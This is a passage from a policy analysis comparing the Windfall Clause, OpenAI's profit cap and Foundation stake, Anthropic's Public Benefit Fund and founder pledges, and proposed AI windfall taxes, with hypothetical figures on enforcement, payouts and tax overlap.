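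A company might therefore conclude that breaking the promise is cheaper than keeping it. Suppose keeping it would cost $250.8bn, while breaking it would mean $1bn in legal fees and a 30% chance of having to pay the full amount. The expected cost of breaking it would be about $76bn, not counting the damage to the company's reputation, which could be severe.

Bridge suggests several fixes but has doubts about most of them. The contract could let a panel of experts decide how likely a windfall was, but companies would push for sceptics to be appointed. It could state that both sides consider a windfall realistic, but a court might strike this out as a disguised penalty. The distributor could also demand regular access to the company's confidential plans, which few companies would grant.

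A commitment to deliver shares is more promising, because English courts regard some shares as irreplaceable and may order a company to hand them over instead of paying damages. Issuing the shares could require 75% of shareholders' votes, but this would be no obstacle at Google DeepMind, whose only shareholder is Alphabet.

Bridge shelved the project in 2023 and urged qualified lawyers to check the analysis, which covers only English law. A company could choose another country's law for its contract. American law, for example, implies a duty of good faith in every contract, whereas English courts have been hostile even to good-faith duties written into the contract. Still, Bridge believes other countries with legal systems based on England's probably share the problem, and advises supporters of the Clause to have significantly less confidence in it.

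### A signatory too powerful to sue

A company that earned 2% of the world's output would be among the most powerful organisations in existence, and it might have better AI than the courts or the government. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it could outspend any opponent, find loopholes nobody had foreseen, or bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. In the extreme year, a legal budget of $10bn would be about 0.4% of the imaginary company's profit, while the distributor might have received only small sums until then.

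*The Windfall Clause* proposes a few terms to help the distributor enforce the contract. The contract could name courts with wide reach and a strong record of enforcing their judgments. It could also make the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees and give the distributor access to any AI that would help the signatory in court. These terms would help in an ordinary dispute, but the distributor would also need a court to enforce the terms themselves.

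They also suggest giving the distributor a stake in the company. If the company handed over special shares when it signed, the distributor would already own its part of any windfall and would not have to sue for it. The shares could be designed to pay out only when profits became extreme, so they need not cost the company more than a cash promise it intended to keep. A company able to defy the courts could also refuse to honour these shares, but its other shareholders would then have reason to worry, because their own claim on the profits depends on the same law.

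## What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give away

No AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause, not even OpenAI, which helped fund the proposal. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 121 people answered the question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020). They gave a 1% chance that a major company would do so by 2025, and none did.

OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns, and a charitable foundation now owns about a quarter of the company. Anthropic has set aside shares for a public benefit fund and matches its employees' donations, and its founders say they will give away most of their shares. A Windfall Clause would have brought in nothing from either company so far, but shares can be worth a lot even when a company is losing money.

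### The cap on OpenAI investors' returns

OpenAI began as a non-profit. By 2019 it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a company that could accept investors' money but capped their returns. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the non-profit (OpenAI, 2019). Employees' returns were also capped.

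In TechCrunch's example, a $10m investment would reach the cap after returning $1bn. The table shows how the money would have been divided.

| Total return on $10m | Investor keeps | Non-profit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $400m | $400m | $0 |
| $1bn | $1bn | $0 |
| $3bn | $1bn | $2bn |

If the $10m had bought 1% of a company worth $1bn, the investor's stake would reach $1bn when the company was worth $100bn, or $200bn if later share sales had diluted the stake to 0.5%. Even then, the non-profit would receive nothing until the company paid out more than the investor was allowed to keep. OpenAI has never made a profit, so the cap presumably never produced a payment.

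Like Bostrom's trillion-dollar ceiling, the cap shared no profits until the company was extremely successful, and all profits after that. OpenAI said it expected success to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. To protect the arrangement from them, OpenAI allowed only a minority of the non-profit's directors to hold a financial stake in the company, and barred those who did from voting on payouts to investors.

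The 100x cap applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested a few months later, was not part of the first round, and OpenAI didn't disclose Microsoft's cap. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now".

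OpenAI then loosened the cap. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap of 100 times the original investment would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate it would have doubled in about four years and reached roughly 1,540 times the investment after 15 years. The investor in the example could then have kept $15.4bn.

### The exchange of the cap for a stake

In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns. It had said in 2019 that it might "update our implementation as the world changes". The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, and Microsoft held 27%.

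The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to acquire more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's shares at $140.2bn at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8bn.

OpenAI needed the consent of two state attorneys general, who supervise charities and their assets. The negotiations took about 18 months. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, let the restructuring go ahead on several conditions:

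- The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the company from releasing a model.
- OpenAI must notify the Delaware attorney general before making major changes to its governance.
- OpenAI will remain in California.

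These conditions protect the Foundation's control of the company, but they don't determine how much money the Foundation must give away. That control depends on the Foundation's directors being willing to overrule the company, and nearly all of them also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect.

### When the cap would have paid more

The stake gives the Foundation a share of every dollar of OpenAI's value, while the cap would have given it everything above a threshold. That threshold depends on the total investors and employees could keep, which isn't public. If they had invested $50bn under caps averaging 10 times their money, the total would be $500bn. If they had invested $100bn under caps averaging 20 times, it would be $2tn.

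The table compares the two arrangements on both assumptions. It is simplified in three ways: OpenAI pays out its entire value, the non-profit gets nothing under the cap until everyone else has reached their limit, and the Foundation's stake stays at 26%. The last two rows use the imaginary company's value, which at 20 times its profit is $4tn in the ordinary year and would be $48tn in the extreme year.

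| Value of OpenAI | 26% stake | Cap, $500bn limit | Cap, $2tn limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500bn | $130bn | $0 | $0 |
| $1tn | $260bn | $500bn | $0 |
| $4tn | $1.04tn | $3.5tn | $2tn |
| $48tn | $12.5tn | $47.5tn | $46tn |

The two arrangements are worth the same when the value above the limit equals 26% of the whole:

*Break-even value = combined limit ÷ 0.74*

The cap gives the non-profit more once OpenAI is worth over $676bn if the limit is $500bn, or over $2.7tn if the limit is $2tn. If the annual 20% increase had applied to every cap, a $500bn limit would have grown to $7.7tn after 15 years, and the cap would have given the non-profit more only if OpenAI was worth over $10.4tn.

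The stake is therefore better for the Foundation if OpenAI does moderately well, and the cap would have been better in the extreme case that a windfall policy is meant for. The warrant narrows the gap, but if OpenAI were worth $48tn, the Foundation would need to own about 96% of it to match what a $2tn cap would have paid.

Even a small chance of that outcome affects the comparison. Suppose OpenAI has a 1% chance of being worth $48tn and is otherwise worth $500bn. With a $2tn limit, the cap would be worth $460bn on average and the stake about $254bn, not counting the warrant. But shares are harder to take away than a promise about distant profits, and OpenAI had already started to weaken the promise. The Foundation can also sell shares and spend the proceeds long before OpenAI pays its investors anything.

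### What the OpenAI Foundation has spent

The Foundation has given away very little compared with what it owns. With $167bn, it is the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which draws on a tax filing obtained by *The New York Times*. In 2025 it gave about $41m, or 0.025% of those assets, to more than 200 organisations.

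That year isn't a fair test, because the Foundation received its stake only in October. It has since sped up. Over the past eight months it has approved $1bn in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars.

When OpenAI restructured, the Foundation made an initial commitment of $25bn, split between health and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to protect society from the risks of AI. No law makes the Foundation spend a minimum amount each year, according to *OpenAI基金会的资金，会有多少投向AI风险防控？* (产经前哨, 2026). At $1bn every eight months, it would take almost 17 years to approve $25bn in grants.

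American private foundations, by contrast, generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be $8.4bn for a fund of $167bn. The OpenAI Foundation would have to sell shares to raise that much, since OpenAI has no profits to pay dividends from. Large sales would reduce the foundation's share of any later windfall, which gives it a reason to wait, but the same reason could justify waiting indefinitely.

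### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic never capped its investors' returns. In October 2026, a month before going public, it promised 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to non-profits and direct payments to "specific populations" as possible uses, and gives workers affected by AI as an example of people the fund might help. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

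The fund received 846.8 million shares. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued them at about $74bn at the closing price of $87.64 on 23 November. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a baseline, which is reportedly the IPO price of $83. The next addition could therefore come at about $124.50 a share.

These additions could make the fund's share grow with the size of the windfall, much as the Windfall Clause's brackets do. Suppose each step is 50% above the last, starting from the IPO value of $1.5tn. At $4tn, Anthropic would have passed two steps and the fund could hold 9% of the company. At $48tn, it would have passed eight and the fund could hold 21%. If the company then earned $2.4tn a year, 21% of the profit would be $504bn before tax, about twice what the Clause would require. But if the board never added shares, the fund's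 5% of the profit would be $120bn, less than half of what the Clause would require.

The fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright, not an independent charity. Anthropic says it chose this structure so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. Until the fund sells or donates its shares, they remain inside the Anthropic group, and the other shareholders still own them indirectly. Anthropic has promised more information about how the fund will make decisions but has not announced when the fund will start giving money away.

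### The employees and the seven founders

Anthropic also matches shares that its employees donate. According to Canelakes, about half of the staff take part. The company gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each donated by newer staff. The matching shares carry no general vote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

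Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Together they held about 1.69 billion shares before the IPO, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The table combines that number with the estimates in Canelakes's article, adjusted to the same share price.

| Commitment | Who gives up the shares | Value at $87.64 a share |
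|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | $74bn |
| Matching donations | Anthropic | $49bn |
| Employees' donations | Employees | $21bn |
| Founders' pledges | Founders | $118bn |

The total is about $262bn, but only $123bn of that would come from Anthropic itself. The rest was promised by individuals, mostly the founders. Anthropic described the founders' pledges in its prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The founders haven't settled when they will give, how much at a time or to whom.

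None of these amounts is cash, and a fall in the share price would reduce them all. Charities will also have to wait. Most employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders face restrictions on most of theirs for up to a year after the IPO. Donations made through a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants, could take even longer to reach charities because such funds have no minimum annual payout. The donor usually gets the tax deduction straight away.

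Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he expects AI donors to act with more urgency because they see both great danger and great promise in the technology. Anthropic has also committed smaller sums outside the fund, including $200m for research and other work on AI's effects on jobs, $150m for a fellowship that places people at non-profits, and $50m for charities in the San Francisco area.

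### Who controls Anthropic

An Anthropic founder could give away 98% of the ordinary shares they held at the IPO and still help decide how the company's controlling share votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. A company belonging to the founders holds this share, and a founder can remain part of the arrangement while keeping only 2% of their ordinary shares from the IPO.

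The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses a majority of the company's board. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of the seven directors and shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. The trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Existing trustees choose new ones, so neither the founders nor outside shareholders appoint them.

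The trust's shares also have no claim on profits, so it has no money of its own to distribute. But it elects a majority of the board that decides whether to add shares to the Public Benefit Fund. The trustees could choose directors who favour generous additions, though they can't make a founder keep a personal pledge.

The trust's power has limits too. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it would gain power if enough founders left. Employees have a special class of shares that can vote only on certain matters.

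Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This lets them accept lower profits for a good reason, but it doesn't require any particular donation. Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, so members of the public cannot sue even if the company promised to help them.

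### Who could enforce or change the promises

The commitments differ greatly in how hard they would be to abandon.

| Commitment | Who could enforce it | Who could change it | Changed so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | The non-profit and state attorneys general | OpenAI, subject to the attorneys general | Loosened, then removed in 2025 |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | The Foundation, as a shareholder | The Foundation, by selling; OpenAI, by issuing more shares | No known change in terms |
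| OpenAI Foundation's $25bn | Mainly its own board | Its own board | No known change |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Mainly Anthropic itself | Anthropic's board | No known change since October 2026 |
| Anthropic's donation matching | Probably employees who have already donated | Anthropic, at least for future donations | Newer staff get a smaller match |
| Founders' pledges | Nobody | Each founder | No known withdrawal |
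| Long-Term Benefit Trust's board seats | The trust, as a shareholder | Founders and employees together | No known override |

The Foundation's stake is the most secure of the financial commitments because OpenAI has already handed over the shares. If the Foundation's directors misused the shares, an attorney general could sue them. Very slow spending would be harder to challenge, since a charity's directors can usually argue that waiting will let them do more good later.

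Anthropic's fund lacks that outside protection for now. Because it belongs to Anthropic and isn't a charity, attorneys general probably have much less power over it. Investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus, but they would have little reason to complain if Anthropic kept shares it had promised to give away. The strongest pressure on Anthropic's board might be public criticism, and perhaps the anger of employees who joined partly because of its mission. Anthropic could make the promise much firmer by transferring the shares to an independent charity.

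A contract, a controlling non-profit and two attorneys general backed OpenAI's profit cap, but the company still replaced it before it paid anything out. Because the attorneys general gave the non-profit a strong position in the negotiations, OpenAI couldn't simply cancel the cap and had to offer a stake in return, now worth well over $100bn. Anthropic's founders would not have to offer anything in return if they changed their minds about their pledges.

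### Their proposals for taxes and public funds

Both companies have also supported policies that would apply to their competitors. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, five years before the Sanders bill, Altman proposed that companies above a certain size pay an annual tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares. The shares would go to an American Equity Fund, which would make payments to every adult citizen. A separate tax on land would add to the fund.

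The imaginary company would owe $100bn of shares in the ordinary year, compared with $2tn under the Sanders bill. But it would owe shares every year. If the fund kept them all, it would own more than a fifth of the company after ten years and half after 28.

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. It left governments and AI companies to work out how to pay for the fund. OpenAI also suggested relying more on taxes on capital, as wages may make up a smaller part of the tax base. The options included higher taxes on corporate income and large capital gains, and measures aimed at lasting profits from AI. Those measures come close to an excess profits tax, but OpenAI didn't propose a rate or a benchmark.

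Anthropic has mostly published other people's ideas. It held a symposium where researchers discussed how governments could respond to AI's economic effects. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, notes that Korinek and Lockwood used the symposium to argue for taxes on tokens, robots and digital services. Anthropic's summary of policy ideas, published in October 2025, also included national wealth funds with stakes in AI companies. The company presented these as options to study and didn't endorse them.

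Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further in a personal capacity. He has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from AI models, and in a January 2026 essay he argued that the inequality AI might cause would "justify a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds". In the same essay, Roll Call reports, he warned billionaires that they will get "a bad version designed by a mob" if they don't support a well-designed tax.

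## Taxes and voluntary commitments compared

Altman and Amodei have both called for taxes that would apply to their own companies, which have also promised to give money away. The table shows what the imaginary company would owe or hand over under the main tax schemes and voluntary commitments if it didn't change its behaviour and one government could tax all of its profit.

| Type | Scheme | Ordinary year | Extreme year |
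|---|---|---|---|
| Annual tax | Excess profits tax, 20% above a 10% return | $28bn | $400bn |
| Annual tax | House bill, 3% of AI sales | $15bn | $180bn |
| Annual tax | Pillar Two, 15% minimum including tax already paid | up to $30bn | up to $360bn |
| Annual tax in shares | Altman's proposal, 2.5% of market value | $100bn | $1.2tn |
| Profit reallocated between countries | Pillar One | $37.5bn | $450bn |
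| One-off share transfer | Sanders bill, 50% | $2tn | $24tn |
| One-off share transfer | A stake like the OpenAI Foundation's, 26% | $1.04tn | $12.5tn |
| One-off share transfer | A fund like Anthropic's, 5% | $200bn | $2.4tn |
| Annual donation | Windfall Clause | $0.8bn | $250.8bn |
| Annual donation | Bostrom's trillion-dollar ceiling | $0 | $1.4tn |

The company would transfer the stake only once, so the two figures are the value of the same stake when the company is worth $4tn and $48tn. The profit attached to the shares is easier to compare with a yearly payment. Owning half the company would give a claim on $100bn of pre-tax profit in the ordinary year and $1.2tn in the extreme year, at least three times what the excess profits tax would raise.

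The Windfall Clause raises almost nothing until profits become extreme. The company's profit is 12 times larger in the extreme year than in the ordinary year, but its Clause payment is more than 300 times larger. The excess profits tax raises 35 times as much as the Clause in the ordinary year and only 1.6 times as much in the extreme one.

### The reply to "just tax it"

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe and colleagues concede much of the objection that "Windfall profits should just be taxed." They accept that democratic decisions about sharing wealth are often more legitimate than private ones, and that companies might comply better with a tax because a government has far more power than a charity. They don't intend the Clause to replace taxation, and a private contract couldn't stop a government from taxing the windfall anyway.

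They still see reasons to prefer a promise in some circumstances. They think a promise is more feasible in the near term than a tax whose revenue is shared with the whole world, partly because a company gets more credit for a gift than for obeying tax law. A promise made early should also be harder to lobby away, since a company that already had its windfall could spend enormous sums fighting a new tax. The Clause would benefit people everywhere, while a national tax would mostly benefit the citizens of one country. The best charities can also often do more good per dollar than national governments.

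The big technology companies keep their tax bills low largely by using deductions that the law allows, such as early write-offs. These deductions wouldn't reduce a payment under the Windfall Clause. The Clause therefore has a better measure of profit than current tax law does, but it has no equivalent of a tax authority to collect the money.

### Popular taxes that haven't passed

In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues expected "intense political opposition" to a government taking shares in AI companies, but American voters seem to like the idea. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes a June survey of 1,690 adults in which 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, including 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. Support was lower in a randomly chosen group whose question named Senator Sanders, at 64% overall and 48% among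 Republicans.

Other polls had similar results. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* found that the first choice in nearly every group was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. The youngest adults leaned towards public ownership, retraining and AI safety instead. Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

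Support looks weaker when people choose from a list. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 39.9% of adults selected a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend when they could choose any of seven policies. It was still the most popular option, just ahead of free retraining at 37.3%, and only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing. People may agree with a proposal a pollster reads to them without caring much about it, so this figure is probably a better guide to how many would press for a tax. Opponents of a real bill would also tell voters about its costs, such as a fall in the value of pension funds that own AI shares.

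This support has so far led to bills but no law. Senator Kelly's AI Horizon Fund is now also proposed legislation, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

Companies have been more willing to make promises they design themselves than to sign a Windfall Clause. In July 2026 OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Investors then valued OpenAI at more than $850bn, so the stake was worth about $43bn. The 50% stake that the Sanders bill would require would have been worth about $425bn.

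Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, expects that the administration would need Congress's permission to hold even donated shares, unless it could route them through a government-affiliated body (Nolan, 2026, *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*).

The evidence therefore supports the feasibility claim only in part. A small promise on a company's own terms is easier to get than a tax, but a large and binding promise has been no easier. O'Keefe and colleagues specifically doubted the feasibility of a tax whose revenue would be shared worldwide, and no American bill described here proposes one.

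Companies may also get less credit for a promise than O'Keefe and colleagues hoped. In Verasight's June survey, only 9% of respondents thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. People who distrust these proposals may well distrust promises to donate too, though the survey question wasn't about donations.

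### Taxes and promises that didn't last

Companies can defeat a windfall tax. In 2010 the Australian government proposed a 40% tax on mining profits above a normal return, and the industry ran a national advertising campaign against it. Within two months the governing party replaced its prime minister, partly because of the dispute. His successor negotiated a weaker tax with the three largest mining companies. That tax took effect in 2012, and a new government repealed it in 2014.

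The imaginary company would have far more to spend. In the extreme year, a $10bn campaign against the $400bn excess profits tax would be worth the money if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by more than 2.5 percentage points. But the company would have nearly as strong a reason to escape the Clause, since spending $10bn on lawyers would pay off if it raised the chance of avoiding the $250.8bn donation by more than 4 percentage points.

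OpenAI replaced its profit cap long before any windfall arrived. Its non-profit got a large stake in exchange, mainly because two state attorneys general could object. Much of the private promise's value therefore depended on public officials who enforce the law.

Governments also change taxes in ways that companies dislike. Britain raised its levy on oil and gas profits and extended it by more than four years. A company's promise is less likely to become stricter, because usually only the company can tighten it.

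Tax changes are also easier to anticipate than changes to voluntary commitments. A legislature normally has to debate and vote on a tax cut in public, though a finance ministry can sometimes loosen the rules without a vote. By contrast, the public learned of OpenAI's plan to loosen its cap from a press report.

O'Keefe and colleagues add that a political fight over a windfall would waste both sides' resources, so everyone could gain from a promise that prevented it. Whether a promise would prevent the fight depends on whether the public considers it large enough. In the ordinary year, the Clause takes 0.4% of the imaginary company's profit, which probably wouldn't satisfy people who want half the company.

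### Sharing the money with other countries

If the imaginary company is American, an American excess profits tax would raise enough in the extreme year to pay each American almost $1,200. The Clause would raise $250.8bn, enough to pay everyone in the world about $30. If the distributor divided it equally, people outside the United States would receive roughly $240bn.

Congress could send some of the tax revenue abroad, but it probably wouldn't send much. Foreign aid has usually been around 1% of the federal budget, and in 2025 the government closed USAID, its main aid agency. At 1%, the rest of the world would get $4bn of the $400bn. A Clause with only a 2% chance of being paid in full would be worth more to other countries, about $4.8bn on average. A poor country could therefore reasonably prefer the Clause even if its government thought the company would almost certainly break the promise.

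Other rich countries have also fallen short of their aid commitments. In 1970 the United Nations set an aid target of 0.7% of national income, but the main donor countries together gave 0.33% in 2024. Britain wrote the 0.7% target into law in 2015, cut its aid to 0.5% in 2021 and plans to cut it to 0.3% by 2027. The people in other countries who benefit from that law can't vote for the politicians who decide whether to honour it.

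Countries could instead tax the company themselves, through an arrangement such as Pillar One, but that would divide the money very differently. Suppose a poor country has 2% of the world's population and buys 0.2% of what the company sells. In the extreme year, Pillar One would let the country tax $900m of profit, which would yield $225m at 25%. An equal division of the Clause payment would bring its people about $5bn.

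The proposed Clause has this worldwide reach, but not all voluntary commitments do. OpenAI's 5% stake would have gone to the US government, and Altman's American Equity Fund would pay only adult citizens. Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic is known to have promised to send a particular share of its money abroad. A group of governments could also agree to a tax that benefited everyone.

### How much good each dollar does

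To make up for the difference in revenue, a dollar from the Clause would have to do 35 times as much good as a dollar from the excess profits tax in the ordinary year, and 1.6 times as much in the extreme year. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to income, so a dollar does 50 times as much good for someone living on $1,000 a year as for someone living on $50,000. On that assumption, even in the ordinary year, a Clause that gave everything to very poor people would do more good than a tax that paid for dividends to typical Americans.

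The advantage would shrink as the sums grew. Official aid from the main donor countries totalled about $212bn in 2024, so a Clause payment of $250.8bn would more than double it. Charities would soon run out of the cheapest ways to save lives, and local clinics might not be able to hire staff fast enough to use the money.

A foundation also does no good until it spends its money, and the OpenAI Foundation has been slow to do so. A government can pay out large sums more quickly because it already runs benefits and tax systems that reach most of its citizens.

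O'Keefe and colleagues reply that if a government would spend the money better than charities, the distributor could simply give it to that government. This flexibility is useful, but someone would still have to judge who spends money best, and the distributor might be reluctant to conclude that it should give up control.

### Who has to pay, and who decides

The table compares a typical national tax with the Clause and with the promises that OpenAI and Anthropic have made.

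| | National tax | Windfall Clause | Promises so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to pay | Every company the law covers | Companies that sign | OpenAI, Anthropic and some individuals |
| Who can change the terms | The legislature | The company and the distributor together | Mostly the companies and the individual donors |
| Who benefits abroad | Hardly anyone, unless the legislature decides otherwise | Potentially everyone | Whoever the donors choose |
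| Who chooses the spending | The legislature | The distributor, under its charter | Foundation directors, Anthropic and individual donors |

The first row matters most if several companies share the windfall. Suppose four companies each make a profit of $600bn on capital of $1tn. A 20% excess profits tax on returns above 10% would take $100bn from each, or $400bn in total. If only one of the four had signed the Clause, it would owe the distributor $4.8bn and the other three would owe nothing.

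Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers have started arguing about which tax to adopt before deciding what it is for. A donor can avoid some of that argument by stating a purpose in advance, but the people affected then have no vote on that purpose.

People outside the United States would have no vote on an American tax, just as they have none on a company's voluntary commitment. American elections give Congress the authority to tax an American company, but they don't settle who deserves the profits it made from customers in Brazil or India. The claim that taxes are more legitimate than voluntary commitments is therefore strongest for money earned and spent in the same country. An unelected body distributing a company's voluntary contributions might represent the beneficiaries better than Congress if its directors came from many countries.

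Neither an ordinary tax nor the Clause gives the public control over the company. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the Clause would leave advanced AI in private hands, and that any shares the distributor received would carry no votes. The Sanders bill would give the public half the votes, so people who worry more about the companies' power than about their money have a reason to prefer it.

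But ownership creates a conflict of interest, because the government would both regulate AI companies and profit from them. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) makes this objection without rejecting public shareholding outright. The conflict could also arise at a charity whose wealth is mostly AI shares, such as the OpenAI Foundation, which can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. A cash tax creates a weaker conflict, since the government collects more when profits rise.

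### Could a promise prevent a tax?

A company may promise to share its profits because it wants to avoid a tax. Nolan points out that a small donation of shares before OpenAI goes public would cost the company relatively little and win it a lot of political goodwill.

Suppose the imaginary company, worth $4tn, sees a 30% chance that Congress will take half its shares. Its expected loss is $600bn. If it voluntarily gives the public 5% of its shares, worth $200bn, and this reduces the chance of the tax to 10%, its expected loss, including the gift, falls to $390bn. The company gains $210bn on average at the public's expense. But if the gift had no effect on Congress, the public's expected gain would rise from $600bn to $770bn. Whether the gift helps or harms the public therefore depends on how politicians react to it.

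Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who proposed the share tax, warn that if Congress doesn't act, the alternative may be "corrupt backroom deals". Their concern is more serious if the company gets something in return. Congress can still tax a company after an unconditional gift, but a deal that included a promise not to tax or regulate the company would prevent that, at least for a while.

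A promise could also make a later tax easier to introduce. Bostrom suggested that companies could adopt the common good principle voluntarily and that governments could then write it into laws and treaties. A company that offers the public 5% of its shares has accepted that the public has some claim on them, so the remaining dispute is about the percentage. If several companies had paid small sums under a Windfall Clause for years, legislators could also copy its definition of profit and would know how well it worked.

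The events of 2026 fit both accounts. According to Nolan, Altman had reportedly been privately suggesting public ownership to the administration since early 2025. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, and President Trump talked in early June about making Americans partners in AI companies. By then both Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, were calling for half of the companies' shares. OpenAI's offer of 5% became public in July, after Sanders introduced the bill.

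OpenAI's early suggestions didn't stop politicians from asking for much more, and may have made the idea of public ownership more respectable. The demand for half the company may have made OpenAI more eager to offer 5%. The order of events doesn't establish which influence was stronger. The real test of whether voluntary sharing reduces political demands will come if Congress seriously considers a bill after the companies have given something away.

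### Paying both on the same profit

The Clause applies to profit before tax, so a company that signed it could owe both a donation and a windfall tax on the same profit. In the extreme year, the hypothetical company would owe $504bn in ordinary corporate tax at the statutory US rate of 21%, $400bn in excess profits tax and $250.8bn under the Clause. The total is about $1.15tn, or 48% of its profit.

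The rate that matters for new investment is the combined rate on each additional dollar, which is higher. If no payment reduced any other, the company would lose 61 cents of an extra dollar of excess profit: 21 cents to corporate tax, 20 to the excess profits tax and 20 to the Clause. In the Clause's 50% bracket, it would lose 91 cents. If the excess profits tax were also 40% instead of 20%, it would lose $1.11 and would be better off not earning the dollar.

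Making donations deductible would reduce the overlap. If the company could deduct its Clause payment from both taxes, it would save 41% of $250.8bn, or about $103bn. It would then lose about 53 cents of each extra dollar in the 20% bracket. But the American government would give up $103bn to support a donation that might mostly go abroad, and Congress might well object.

Current American law allows smaller deductions. Since the start of 2026, companies have been able to deduct only the part of their donations between 1% and 10% of taxable income. If taxable income equalled profit, the imaginary company couldn't deduct any of its $0.8bn donation in the ordinary year, because that is less than 1% of $200bn. In the extreme year it could deduct $216bn and would save about $45bn in corporate tax. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how a government could tax windfall profits without allowing a deduction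 for Clause payments.

A government could go further and subtract the donation from the tax bill itself. The company would then pay $400bn in total instead of $650.8bn, not counting ordinary corporate tax. The distributor would still get $250.8bn, but the government's share would fall to $149.2bn. This would remove the double charge entirely, but it would also let the company redirect most of the tax revenue through a private contract.

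### When a tax should replace the Clause

O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively prefer to let a suitable tax replace what the company owes under the Windfall Clause. They think a well-designed global tax with broad legitimacy should qualify, but a badly designed national tax should not.

The distinction is needed to stop a company from escaping the Clause cheaply. If any windfall tax cancelled the Clause, a company whose home government introduced a windfall tax costing it only $50bn in the extreme year would save about $200bn. The company would therefore have a strong reason to lobby for a weak tax, and the rest of the world would lose almost everything it had been promised.

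O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that anyone could define a suitable tax well enough in the contract in advance. They propose that a company could instead ask to set the Clause aside once a tax existed. An independent global body with legal and ethical expertise might then decide whether the tax should replace all or part of the Clause.

Under a partial replacement, the body might reduce the Clause payment by the amount of tax revenue that served the same purposes as the Clause. For example, if $100bn of a $400bn tax went to people around the world, the body could cut the payment by that amount, to $150.8bn. The company would still pay more than under either scheme alone, but the distributor's beneficiaries would be no worse off than before the tax.

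The body's decision could be worth up to $250.8bn a year to the company, so its members would need strong protection from bribery and political pressure. The contract would also have to specify who appointed them and whether the company had to keep paying while it waited for a decision. If it didn't have to, the company could repeatedly ask for the Clause to be set aside and pay nothing for years. Tax authorities in some countries avoid this problem by requiring companies to pay first and dispute the bill afterwards.

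### Korinek and Lockwood's sequence

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood treat voluntary commitments and taxes as tools for different stages of AI development. They place windfall clauses and sovereign wealth funds in a preparatory stage, before AI has replaced most human work, and give taxes a larger role later.

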